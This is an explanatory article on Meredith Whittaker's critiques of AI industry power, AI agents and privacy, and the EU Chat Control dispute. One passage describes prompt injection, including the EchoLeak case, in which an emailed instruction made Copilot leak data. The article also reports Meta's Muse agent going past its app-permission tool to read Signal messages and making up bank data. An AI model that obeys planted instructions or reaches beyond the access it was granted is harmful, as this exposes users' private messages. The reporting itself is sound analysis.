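# Meredith Whittaker's posts on X about AI industry power, AI agents and existential risk

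## Who Meredith Whittaker is and what the X account shows

Meredith Whittaker is the president of Signal, the nonprofit that makes the encrypted messaging app, and a prominent critic of the AI industry. She posts on X as @mer__edith, where she repeatedly makes three claims: AI concentrates power in companies that depend on surveillance, AI agents undermine private communication, and warnings of human extinction misdescribe the danger. Her posts are short and often sarcastic, so readers have to look to her interviews, talks and papers for most of her reasoning.

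A surveillance business model means earning money by collecting data about people and using it to target, predict or influence them. The phrase has been associated with Whittaker since her first months at Signal, when Hinchliffe (2022), in *Signal president Meredith Whittaker is building an alternative*, used it in the headline of a Fortune newsletter. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message, so the company that carries it cannot. An AI agent is an AI system that can go beyond answering questions and carry out tasks for a user across apps and services, such as doing a family's Christmas shopping.

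Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Whittaker has called an EU scanning proposal an existential threat to Signal, and Nolan (2025), in *Signal’s president warns AI agents are an existential threat*, reported a similar warning about AI agents and secure messaging apps. These warnings use "existential" in the ordinary business sense of a threat to a product, so they don't show what she thinks about extinction.

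### Career

Whittaker, a critic of large technology companies, joined Google in 2006 and stayed for more than a decade as it grew into a giant. She had studied literature and critical theory, had no computer science degree, and taught herself what the job required, according to *Meredith Whittaker*, a profile by Strobl (2026) in an Austrian magazine. *Ms. Meredith Whittaker*, a conference biography from the Internet Governance Forum, lists product and engineering teams she led at Google, the Open Research Group, which she founded, and M-Lab, a network for measuring internet performance that she co-founded.

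In 2018 she wrote a petition against Project Maven, a contract under which Google was to develop machine vision for the US military's drone program. More than three thousand employees signed it, and Google did not renew the contract. That November she was a core organizer of the Google walkout, in which over 20,000 employees protested the company's handling of sexual misconduct claims, among other things. She later accused Google of retaliating against her, and left in July 2019.

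In 2017 she and the researcher Kate Crawford had also started the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social effects of AI. The Internet Governance Forum's biography credits her research with drawing attention to surveillance practices and to the concentration of industrial resources that modern AI requires. Those ideas already make up most of the first position. In November 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, confirmed that she had joined as a senior adviser on AI to its chair, Lina Khan. That job ended in 2022, when she moved to Signal.

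She had sat on Signal's board since 2020. In her message announcing the new role, which Signal published in September 2022, she listed "sharpening and broadening Signal's public communications" among her duties, so posting about privacy is close to being part of her job. Signal can benefit when people distrust its competitors or fear other software on their phones. Its nonprofit status reduces that interest but doesn't remove it. The interest is a reason to check her technical claims, but not to dismiss them.

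### The account

Whittaker's account, @mer__edith, mixes Signal announcements, policy campaigns and comments on AI news. Some posts are only service notices. When an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Signal's cloud provider, took the app down on 20 October 2025, she posted a "PSA" that some people could not use Signal and that the problem appeared to be on Amazon's side.

Other posts defend Signal. In March 2025, after senior Trump administration officials mistakenly included a journalist in a Signal group chat about military operations in Yemen, she called the app the "gold standard in private comms" and pointed to its open-source code and nonprofit status. Reuters' *Signal CEO defends app security following US military leak* (2025) noted that she did not directly address the incident.

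Sarcasm makes Whittaker's comments on AI news harder to interpret. A sarcastic post makes its target obvious but leaves out its premises, so it is decent evidence of what she rejects but much weaker evidence of her reasons.

Whittaker's short posts can leave out a lot even when they are serious, as in her exchange with Elon Musk, then X's executive chairman. On the day of the Amazon outage, Musk wrote that he no longer trusted Signal, while promoting X Chat, his own encrypted messaging service. Whittaker replied that the security and hacker community trusts Signal "BECAUSE they can examine it" (Gizmodo, 2025). Her reply left out that the outage itself was little reason for distrust, since Signal does not hold the keys to the encrypted data on Amazon's machines.

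Two developers from the Bitcoin world then objected to the part about examining it. Peter Todd pointed out that Apple's and Google's app stores stand between the published code and the app on a phone, which makes it hard for users to confirm that the two match. Steve Lee added that Signal's Android app had an unresolved problem with reproducible builds, which let anyone rebuild an app from its public code and check that the result is the same. Their objection is fair. Anyone can inspect Signal's published code, which is valuable, but that doesn't prove what is running on a particular phone, and the reply to Musk didn't mention this difference.

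### What survives of the record

No complete public collection of Whittaker's posts exists. One third-party archive listed 123 entries in March 2026, but it repeats some posts and includes only those attached to technology news stories. Counting entries by topic would mostly measure the interests of the news outlets. The archive therefore can't show whether she posts more about AI agents than about extinction, or whether she has grown more hostile to AI companies over time.

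The archive's dates are not always reliable either. It lists a post from the Amazon outage under both 20 and 21 October 2025, while Gizmodo embedded the original with the date 20 October. The archive probably sometimes uses the date of the story that carried the post. The original post, or a news report that embeds it, is better evidence when available, but the archive can still show that a post existed and roughly what it was about.

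### How far the posts travel

X shows a follower count on each profile and view counts on posts. There is no dated record of either for @mer__edith that supports a figure, so any claim about how many people see a typical post is a guess.

Figures for Signal are easier to find, but they don't measure Whittaker's audience, since people can use the app without reading anything she writes. Signal has about 84,200 followers on its own Mastodon account, and there is no comparable figure for Whittaker's account there. Whittaker told Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press that Signal does not give clear user numbers, and suggested looking at Google's Play store, where the Android app had passed a hundred million downloads. That count includes people who tried the app once and deleted it. In the reply to Musk, she wrote of "hundreds of millions" who trust Signal, a larger number that outsiders have no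 good way to check.

News coverage is better documented. Reuters built a story around the "gold standard" post, and Gizmodo built one around the exchange with Musk. Each was tied to a much bigger story, the first to a leak from the US government and the second to the outage and Musk. Techdirt's *Musk Exploits AWS Outage To Unfairly Slam Signal* (2025) criticized the press for amplifying Musk's criticism, which suggests that he drew much of the attention. The posts clearly can reach reporters, but how often they do so without a larger event is unknown, because the surviving examples are the ones that reporters picked up.

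She also does not depend on X. About a week after the outage, she made her longer argument about why Signal uses Amazon on Bluesky, a rival network. She said that three or four companies own practically the entire infrastructure, so Signal had no real alternative. A Verge article, *‘There isn’t really another choice’*, took its quotations from that thread.

Whittaker's interviews seem to spread at least as well as her posts. In June 2026 Bloomberg published a long conversation in which she said that chatbots are not your friends and described an AI agent with access to Signal as a kind of backdoor. Constantin (2026) reported on it for The Next Web in *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*. Сизов (2026) followed a day later with a Ukrainian version, *Мередіт Віттакер*, and by the end of the month TechNews had covered the interview in Taiwan in *Signal 主席警告 AI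 聊天機器人隱私威脅，Copilot 代辦購物等同植入後門* (2026). Whittaker also said that she occasionally uses AI tools to format documents, which complicates the picture of her as a blanket opponent. She does not ask them questions, because she does not want a system that averages what already exists to replace the work of thinking an idea through.

Whittaker's public influence does not come from her X account alone, although this evidence is not a controlled comparison between her posts and interviews.

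### The Chat Control post and its effect

Changing a law is the most consequential thing a post could do, and the campaign over "Chat Control" comes close enough to examine. "Chat Control" is the common name for the EU's proposed Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse. The European Commission's original 2022 proposal included scanning encrypted content. End-to-end encryption prevents the service from reading messages in transit, so software on a person's own device has to check the content for chosen patterns, which is called client-side scanning.

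In early October 2025 there were reports that Germany, a long-standing opponent, was about to back the plan. Whittaker opposed the shift on X. The archive dates her post 8 October, but this is probably the date of a news story, because the full argument is in a Signal statement under her name dated 3 October, *For a future with privacy, not mass surveillance* (2025).

She wrote that the latest proposals would require phones to check every message, photo and video against a government-mandated database or an AI model. She sees no difference between checking before encryption and checking after it. She argued that attackers would no longer need to break Signal's encryption, because the scanning system's access would give them an easier way in. The damage could not be confined to one country, because a backdoor in one part of a network opens a path into every other part. She cited Germany's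 history of mass surveillance and urged the Ministry of Justice in particular to "hold the line". If Signal had to choose between building in such a system and leaving the market, she wrote, "we would leave the market".

This is effective campaigning because it has a named addressee, a decision due within days and a concrete threat. But it gives almost no space to the concerns of the law's supporters. *EU delays 'chat control' law over privacy concerns* (Birchard and von Braunschweig, 2025) opens with a lonely eleven-year-old girl who was looking for friends and began chatting to a man online. Whittaker's statement mentions protecting children only to call it a guise. A reader who takes the abuse seriously could accept all her technical points and still want to know what she would do instead.

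Within a week, Germany's justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, said that "private communication must never be under general suspicion" and that Germany would not agree to such proposals at EU level, as translated in Maria (2025), *Delighted to be proved wrong*. The vote planned for mid-October did not take place because member states had not agreed on a way forward.

The justice ministry stood firm after Signal asked it to, which is consistent with the campaign having worked. But Hubig and other officials insisted that Germany's position had never changed, CyberScoop reported. Their denial is weak evidence, because governments tend to present reversals as consistent with their earlier positions. Still, it is quite possible that the ministry had been opposed all along, and that the reported shift was happening elsewhere in the government or was never as firm as the reports implied. No official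 has publicly credited Whittaker.

Even if the campaign did tip the decision, the X post was one small part of it. CyberInsider covered the signed statement and the threat to leave, and could have done so without the post. AlgorithmWatch's *The Individual in the Machine* (2025) records that Whittaker had also spoken about privacy at an event with German civil society groups on 25 September, about a week before the statement. It would take evidence from inside the ministry to separate the post's effect from that of the statement, the press coverage, the talk and other lobbying of Berlin, and no such evidence is public.

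Later decisions have partly favoured Signal's position. The digital rights group EFF reported that EU governments agreed on a common position later in 2025 that dropped the forced scanning of encrypted messages, but warned that other problems remained. In July 2026 the European Parliament let through a temporary exemption that allows services to scan unencrypted content if they choose. Parliament had repeatedly rejected surveillance without suspicion before, and Rudl (2026), in *Freiwillige Chatkontrolle geht mit Verfahrenstrick durch*, attributes the result to an unusual procedural manoeuvre by its president, Roberta Metsola.

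At the start of December 2026, the permanent law was still under negotiation. Negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They had not yet agreed how far voluntary scanning of other content could go, or whether detection should be limited to specific targets and require a judge's approval. Opponents did not think they had won, and in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026), the campaigner Patrick Breyer publicized an open letter in which nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

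## The case that AI concentrates power in surveillance companies

Whittaker opposed governments over Chat Control. Her first position on AI is about companies, and she thinks privacy campaigners were too lenient with them in the past. Whittaker (2024), in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, told a conference of security researchers that the people who won the right to use strong encryption in the 1990s had treated the state as the only threat. Their victory left companies to decide where to use encryption, and companies quickly protected payments but mostly left email readable.

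### From advertising to AI

Whittaker's account starts in 1997, when the Clinton administration published a framework for internet commerce. The framework endorsed advertising as the way to pay for online services and put no limits on what data private companies could collect. Advertisers want to know whom they are reaching, so the framework rewarded surveillance as well as permitting it. Subscriptions and public funding were also under discussion, and Whittaker doesn't regard the outcome as inevitable. By the 2010s, Google, Meta and a few others had enormous stores of data, the data centres to process it, and billions of regular users.

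Whittaker's account of AI begins in the early 2010s, when researchers showed that techniques from the late 1980s could do new things with far more data and computing power. Her example is AlexNet, an image-recognition system. Google soon hired all of its authors, and Meta hired Yann LeCun, whose 1980s work it built on. In her view, the advance came from scale, which the advertising companies already had. They used AI to improve ad targeting and news feeds, and the race to build bigger models gave them a reason to collect more data. AI systems also produce data about people, for example by estimating someone's mood from a camera image. In 2023 she said of AI and surveillance that "the Venn diagram is a circle," in remarks that Thought Shrapnel reproduces.

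Large models need customers as well. In a conversation with the AI Now Institute, Whittaker listed market reach and capital alongside data and computing, and said that OpenAI had to join up with Microsoft because it couldn't build its systems without Microsoft's cloud. A prize speech excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker, Winner of 2024 Helmut Schmidt Future Prize* (2024) makes the stronger claim that only a handful of American and Chinese firms can create and deploy large-scale AI from start to finish, and that everyone else licenses infrastructure.

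The argument is strongest on money and computing, and weakest on data. Researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards, using labelled photographs that academics had assembled. Language models learn mainly from web pages, books and code. Companies often took that material without asking, but it is different from the records of clicks and purchases they use to sell advertising. Whittaker uses "surveillance" broadly enough to cover much of it. If the word means only tracking people for advertising, then advertising did more to fund AI than to supply its training data.

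She also underrates the science. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) wrote that the decade's advances "were not due to fundamental scientific breakthroughs". That is hard to reconcile with the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models. But Google researchers invented it, which lends some support to her argument about who had the resources.

Microsoft and Amazon make most of their money from software, shopping and cloud services. Whittaker accounts for them in the keynote by saying that technology companies either profit from surveillance advertising or provide infrastructure to those that do. Providing infrastructure is a much looser connection to surveillance, since hospitals and banks rent the same servers.

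### Three posts from 2024

On X, Whittaker tends to post examples of this argument without laying out the reasoning. In May 2024 Slack users noticed a policy that let the workplace chat service use their messages and files to develop machine-learning models unless their employer opted out. Whittaker replied that Signal would never do this, because it doesn't collect the data. The policy is a good example of how data a company already holds becomes material for AI. But Slack said these models did things like recommend channels and emoji, and that it didn't train generative AI on customer data. Slack also makes its money from subscriptions, so advertising can't explain the policy.

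Later that month she attacked AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google had just placed at the top of its search results. They were already notorious for advice such as adding glue to pizza sauce. The launch is a decent illustration of Google's market reach, though the bad answers themselves aren't evidence of concentrated power. Google could put an unreliable product in front of a huge audience overnight because people were already searching there, while a startup with better summaries had nowhere comparable to put them.

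Whittaker's joke in December 2024 was about how Microsoft and OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and the industry presents it as a turning point for humanity. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that an agreement between the two companies defined it as AI able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, whether a product counted as AGI would depend on its profits rather than its intelligence. The joke fits her view that grand talk about AI, including warnings of extinction, serves the companies that sell it.

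The definition did have a practical use, because OpenAI's board could trigger a clause that would cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology (AI Now Institute, 2025), and profits are much easier to verify than intelligence. So the contract is poor evidence of what researchers at either company think AGI is. It better supports Whittaker's broader complaint, because two companies were privately negotiating control of a technology that they expected to affect everyone.

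### Public money for academic computing

Whittaker had more room to develop her argument in a thread on Mastodon. The surviving copy is undated, but the thread appears to answer a Washington Post story that *Silicon Valley Is Pricing Academics Out of AI Research* (2024) dates to 10 March 2024, so she probably wrote it then or soon after. There is no confirmed version on X.

In the story, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li urged President Biden to fund a national store of computing power and data for researchers. Congress was considering a bill along these lines, the CREATE AI Act, which congresswoman Anna Eshoo said "essentially democratizes AI", according to ITPro Today.

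Whittaker agreed that academics can't pay retail prices for computing on this scale, so they get it cheaply or free by attaching themselves to a large technology company, and that this should worry anyone who cares about academic independence. But she opposed having the government pay Google, Amazon or Microsoft to give academics access, because this would send public money to the companies whose dominance caused the problem and make their way of doing AI even more normal. She also asked whether AI deserves money that could go to libraries, parks and schools, and where the proof was.

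Her diagnosis holds up well. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) found that no university could build a frontier system to match industry's, and that companies had over a thousand times more computing power. Her objection to the remedy applies fully if the government spends the money on vouchers for commercial clouds, but much less if it pays for a publicly owned supercomputer, although chipmakers would still profit. Researchers at Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, worry that without this spending the frontier will stay with industry and academics will leave to join it. She doesn't answer that concern in the thread, unless her answer is that universities should want less of this kind of AI.

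In the thread, Whittaker called generative AI roughly "a solution in search of a problem" big enough to justify the cost. Businesses have since found many uses they will pay for, and TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* names generative AI as the main force behind the cloud market's growth in late 2025. This spending undermines her doubts about demand, but most of it goes to the companies she was worried about.

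### Why she thinks open models don't bring independence

Whittaker thinks that people expect too much of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, as a remedy for a few companies' control of AI. In her view, this is because the models benefit from the reputation of open-source software. In a February 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute, she said that open-source software had precise licences and arguably did decentralize power. A programmer with the source code and an ordinary computer can usually rebuild and change a program. Someone with a model's parameters can adapt the model, but making the next one takes huge amounts of data, labour and computing, and serving a model to millions of people also takes infrastructure.

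She had made a longer version of this case with David Widder and Sarah Myers West in a 2024 Nature paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They examined what openness could change about models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. They found that outsiders benefit from being able to inspect, reuse and build on open systems, but concluded that openness alone doesn't disturb the concentration of power. Free tools can even add to it. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, two frameworks for building AI models, and what outside developers build with a company's framework fits easily into that company's own systems.

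None of this makes her an opponent of open models. She said in the interview that running one on your own premises may be necessary to keep data confidential, and that Signal uses a small open-source model, which runs entirely on the phone, to find faces in photos so that users can blur them. She also said that large language models are too big to run on a device, but this is true only of the larger ones. Apple and Google already ship small language models that run on phones, although these are far weaker than the best systems.

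### Cheap models, expensive chips

Her opponents point out how many companies now make good models. Brookings noted that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap model rattled markets in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund and wasn't one of the large firms that Beijing had favoured. A July 2025 blog post that reuses her title, *The steep cost of capture*, objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral are not the old giants. OpenAI's founders set out to avoid this concentration of power. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

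Good models have also become cheaper to build. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, accepted that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's latest release at a fraction of the computing cost, and Brookings counted more than a million open-source models. Both findings are evidence against a secure monopoly on models. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* adds that after several years of investigations, lasting market power and demonstrable harm to competition "remain elusive".

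The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that a cheap or downloadable model doesn't disperse power if a few companies still own the chips, the clouds and the routes to customers. It said DeepSeek's efficiency had left the cloud companies' dominance intact. Whittaker co-founded the institute and still advises it, so it isn't an independent source, but the ownership figures mostly support its argument.

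Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI ranked Google first, thanks to the chips Google designs itself. Chinese companies held just over 5%, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, and their share had fallen. The quality of Chinese models is therefore not evidence that ownership of computing power has become less concentrated.

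The new rivals OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the leading developers together probably used less than half. That leaves a lot for everyone else, but they will usually be renting it from the same cloud providers.

Cloud services show a similar pattern. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put their share at 61%, 62% and 63% in the third quarters of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The jump to 67% may come from a different definition of the market, so it is safer to conclude that their share is rising slowly. Newcomers do enter the market, but CoreWeave,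 which went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue within two years, still had only a little over 1% of it.

Cheaper models haven't hurt the cloud companies so far. Quarterly cloud spending rose from $68 billion in late 2023 to $119 billion at the end of 2025, a period that included DeepSeek's launch in early 2025.

These figures are compatible with the competition economists' view, because the two sides mean different things by power. Five companies that own most of the chips can still compete hard for customers. Amazon's cloud share fell by two percentage points in the year to mid-2026 while Google's rose by two, and OpenAI can make Microsoft compete with Oracle and CoreWeave for its business. Economists may therefore find no monopoly prices. Whittaker is asking who decides what these systems are for, and price competition among five companies doesn't give the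 public a say in that.

The word "surveillance" is harder to defend, because a company that charges for a model has less need to profile its users than one that sells advertising. But OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, so the newer AI companies may also move towards advertising.

### Signal on Amazon's servers

The Amazon outage of October 2025 showed that Signal depends on one of the companies its president, Meredith Whittaker, criticizes. Whittaker told users she was surprised that so many of them hadn't known this, Combs (2025) reported in *Signal's president blames 'concentration of power' after AWS disruption fallout*. She defended this dependence on Mastodon and Bluesky by arguing that a global messaging service can't avoid Amazon and its few peers, according to heise online's *"No realistic alternative": Signal boss defends use of AWS*.

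Critics replied that Signal had chosen a centralized design. Email and some messaging systems run across thousands of independent servers, so one company's outage doesn't cut everyone off. The criticism is fair, because "no realistic alternative" is true only for a service built the way Signal is. But centralization lets Signal improve its encryption for everyone at once, without waiting for thousands of operators to update. A nonprofit that wanted to carry live calls worldwide from its own machines would still have to build data centres on several continents.

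The outage supports her claim about concentration better than her claim about surveillance. Amazon could interrupt Signal but couldn't read its messages, so a company can evidently have a lot of power over a service without learning what its users say.

### Tumbler Ridge and the reporting of violent chats

The company that runs an AI chatbot can usually read its users' conversations. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities" but had not told the police, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. After meeting Canadian politicians, Altman promised to report threats directly to the national police and to review accounts that OpenAI had already flagged. *OpenAI's safety pledges in the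 wake of Tumbler Ridge aren't AI regulation*, a 2026 column on QOSHE, calls the pledges surveillance.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026) introduces a podcast on which Whittaker discussed the case. AllMind AI's automated digest of the interview, *Signal's Meredith Whittaker on AI*, lists the danger of mandatory scanning spreading to political dissent as one of its themes. The digest is weak evidence of what she said, but it matches her 2024 keynote, where she described how Meta gave police in Nebraska unencrypted Messenger messages that helped to convict a mother and daughter in an abortion case. If a company can give police a killer's messages, it can also give them messages like these, and the government of the day decides what counts as a crime. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *The danger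 of government-controlled Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised a related fear that Canadians' private AI conversations would be brought under state surveillance.

Scanning everyone would also produce many false alarms. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and a filter catches every attacker but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. For each attacker, police would then receive reports on about a thousand innocent people, many of them novelists, teenagers and people in distress.

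But OpenAI had already found this account and judged it dangerous enough to ban. Telling the police about a specific threat that staff have already reviewed invades privacy much less than searching everyone's chats for new ones, and Whittaker's argument against it is considerably weaker. Her best reply is probably that requiring companies to report known threats would soon lead to wider searches, because the public would blame them for threats they had failed to look for.

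Signal avoids the dilemma because it can't read its users' messages, which also means that some people almost certainly plan crimes on it without its knowledge. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer gets the same privacy, since no company can read or report the chat. Downloadable models may do little to weaken the cloud companies' hold on the market, but they let people use AI without being watched, and Whittaker gives this too little weight in her critique of open models.

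## The case that AI agents undermine private communication

In March 2025 Whittaker posted "I did. Because it does." on X, standing by a warning about AI agents that she had given at SXSW, a festival in Austin, Texas. She gave the warning on 7 March in a keynote with the podcaster Guy Kawasaki, *A Conversation About Online Security and Confidentiality with Signal President Meredith Whittaker* (2025). The post contains no argument, so readers need the talk to judge the warning.

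### The concert example

Whittaker asked the audience to imagine an agent that finds a concert, books the tickets, puts the evening in your calendar and tells your friends. You could then put your brain in a jar, she joked. The agent would need access to several things:

- your web browser, and the ability to operate it, to find the concert
- your credit card details, to pay
- your calendar, to add the event
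- your messaging app, to text your friends

She said this would take something like root permission, which gives nearly unlimited access to a device and which ordinary apps don't get. The agent would probably also work with unencrypted data.

Signal's encryption works correctly in this example. But once your phone has decrypted a friend's message, it is ordinary text, and an agent can read it from the screen, a notification or a file. An outgoing message is exposed too, because the agent writes it before Signal encrypts it. If the agent's AI model runs in a data centre, the phone also sends the text to the AI company over a separate connection.

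Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* reports that Whittaker described this as breaking the "blood-brain barrier" between the operating system and apps. Signal can make promises about its own app but not about the operating system it runs on.

"Root permission" is an exaggeration for this errand. To tell friends that the tickets are booked, an agent only needs permission to send a message, not to read old ones. But if a friend replies that Friday doesn't work, the agent has to read the reply to help any further.

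Her later example is harder to rebut. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had predicted that Microsoft's Copilot could do all of a user's Christmas shopping by following family group chats to learn who wants what. In her Bloomberg interview, Whittaker called this agent a kind of backdoor. Constantin reported that she listed what it would need, including her card, home address, Signal messages and the ability to write to her siblings for her. Permission to send messages wouldn't be enough, because the agent learns what to buy by reading the chat.

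A backdoor usually means a hidden way in, whereas someone who turns on Copilot gives it access deliberately. But their siblings' messages are exposed too, even though the siblings didn't make that choice. Signal has never been able to stop a person from showing a chat to someone else, but an agent does so automatically for every chat it can see, without anyone meaning to betray a confidence.

In a 2025 essay for The Economist, Whittaker mainly blamed operating system makers, accusing them of "hollowing out" Signal's ability to guarantee privacy.

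### Muse reads Signal messages

The best evidence that this happens in practice came in November 2026. Meta had launched its Muse agent in September, and people had downloaded it more than ten million times. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reported for Reuters that Muse had reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal. The employee wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps".

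Reuters worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute to find out how Muse could read Signal messages. Muse has a tool for choosing which apps to connect, but it bypassed that tool when the testers asked it to read the messages. On an Android phone, it took the text from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with accessibility settings, which are meant to help people with disabilities use computers. The same requests failed on an iPhone, according to Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026).

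Whittaker runs Signal and co-founded AI Now, so neither is a neutral tester. Their tests also show what Muse can do when asked, not how often it does so unprompted. But Meta didn't deny that Muse could access the messages. It called the cases isolated and said that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reports that a Meta employee had found notification access was on by default, while a spokesperson said that Android users have to opt in.

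Even if the spokesperson is right, someone who works at Meta didn't realize what she had agreed to, and ordinary users are unlikely to do better.

Other employees reported that Muse had sent them bank balances that weren't theirs. These reports are much weaker evidence, because Meta said the model had made up the data in many such messages, and Reuters couldn't establish whether any of it was real.

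### Prompt injection

Muse read those messages without an attacker's involvement, but prompt injection lets an outsider use the same access. The attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system will read, so that the system follows them. The agent looking for a concert might open a web page containing a hidden instruction to forward recent messages to a stranger. A language model receives both the user's request and the web page as text, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from information. Whittaker told Nolan that an agent's access to Signal messages is "an attack vector" that "really nullifies our reason for being".

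The attack works on real products. In June 2025 security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. An attacker could email an employee instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, it could retrieve the email as background, follow the instructions and leak internal company data, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

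Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, which helps, but OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. A low success rate isn't very reassuring when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes a hundred has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. It is safer to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage, for example by having the agent ask before it sends anything to a new recipient.

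### Recall and the stored screen

An agent is more useful if it remembers what you did last month, but the record it needs for this is also worth stealing. Microsoft's Recall, a feature of Windows 11, takes a screenshot every few seconds and turns the text into a searchable database on the computer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*, notes that this can preserve messages that were set to disappear. Someone who breaks into a computer running Recall could therefore find conversations that both people thought were gone.

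Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, and researchers soon showed that other software could easily copy its database. Microsoft then delayed the launch, encrypted the data and made the feature opt-in. These changes address much of the risk for people who don't want Recall, but those people can't tell whether someone they are writing to has turned it on.

### Do long tasks fail?

Whittaker and Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's vice president of strategy and global affairs, also argue that agents are unreliable. They made this case in "AI Agent, AI Spy", a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany, in December 2025. hapticpaper's *Signal leaders warn agentic AI is an insecure, unreliable surveillance risk* (2026) summarizes their security argument that broad, lasting access to accounts, messages and files creates a single place where an attack can do outsized damage.

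Their reliability argument is a calculation of how errors compound. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and a single error ruins the task, the agent completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and a thirty-step task about 21% of the time.

The arithmetic is right, but agents can notice mistakes and fix them. An agent that picks the wrong date may see it on the confirmation page and go back. If it repairs four out of five errors, only 1% of steps end in a lasting mistake, and its chance of completing thirty steps rises to about 74%.

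The best agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such a task can easily involve two hundred steps. If an agent had a 95% chance of success at each step and couldn't recover from mistakes, it would complete all of them less than once in 25,000 attempts. Agents must therefore recover from most of their mistakes or make far fewer than this calculation assumes, and probably both.

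An agent working on software can run tests and undo a bad change, but it can't unsend a message that a friend has already read or reliably get a refund on concert tickets. So the argument is still somewhat persuasive for actions that are hard to reverse.

It also does little to support Whittaker's case about privacy, because a flawless agent would have to read just as many messages as an error-prone one. More people would be willing to give a flawless agent access, so her privacy warning becomes more important if she is wrong about reliability.

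### The dispute over Google's call scanning

Whittaker was worried about AI built into phones before agents were common. At its annual developer conference on 14 May 2024, Google demonstrated a feature that listens to phone calls for signs of a scam and warns the user. The feature used Gemini Nano, a model small enough to run entirely on the phone. Whittaker wrote on X that this was "incredibly dangerous" because it prepared the way for "centralized, device-level client side scanning". She argued that it was a short step from detecting scams to detecting people who were seeking reproductive care, providing LGBTQ resources or blowing the whistle at a tech company.

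*Google’s call-scanning AI could dial up censorship by default, privacy experts warn* (Lomas, 2024), a TechCrunch article, includes her post and similar reactions. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins, predicted that people might one day have to prove that their data had been scanned before a service would carry it. Michael Veale, who teaches technology law at University College London, expected regulators and legislators to want to abuse the infrastructure. Lukasz Olejnik, an independent privacy researcher, welcomed the scam warnings but feared that the same technology could be used for social control.

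The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi published a rebuttal a day later, *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (2024). It responds to Green, Olejnik and Veale by name and doesn't mention Whittaker, but most of it applies to her post too. Kobeissi mainly argued that scanning on a device doesn't harm privacy as long as the results stay there. Spam filters have read people's email for decades, and phones sort photos by the faces in them. Kobeissi had campaigned against Apple's abandoned 2021 plan to look for child abuse images, but that plan was different because Apple had designed it from the start to report users. Kobeissi called the worry that Google's feature would expand "somewhat reasonable", but wrote that nobody had produced evidence that Google planned this.

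Kobeissi was right about the product itself. Google began releasing the feature to Pixel phone owners in the United States in November 2024. It was off by default, and when it was on, it played a beep to let the other person know. Google said it didn't store the audio or a transcript, or send either to its servers.

Whittaker's post was about where the product could lead, and the disagreement is over which part of a surveillance system is hard to build. Google has built the detection but hasn't started on getting phones to report their owners, so how much it has helped a future government depends on which of the two is harder. Signal's own face-blurring tool also scans photos on the phone, and few people think it brings mass face recognition closer.

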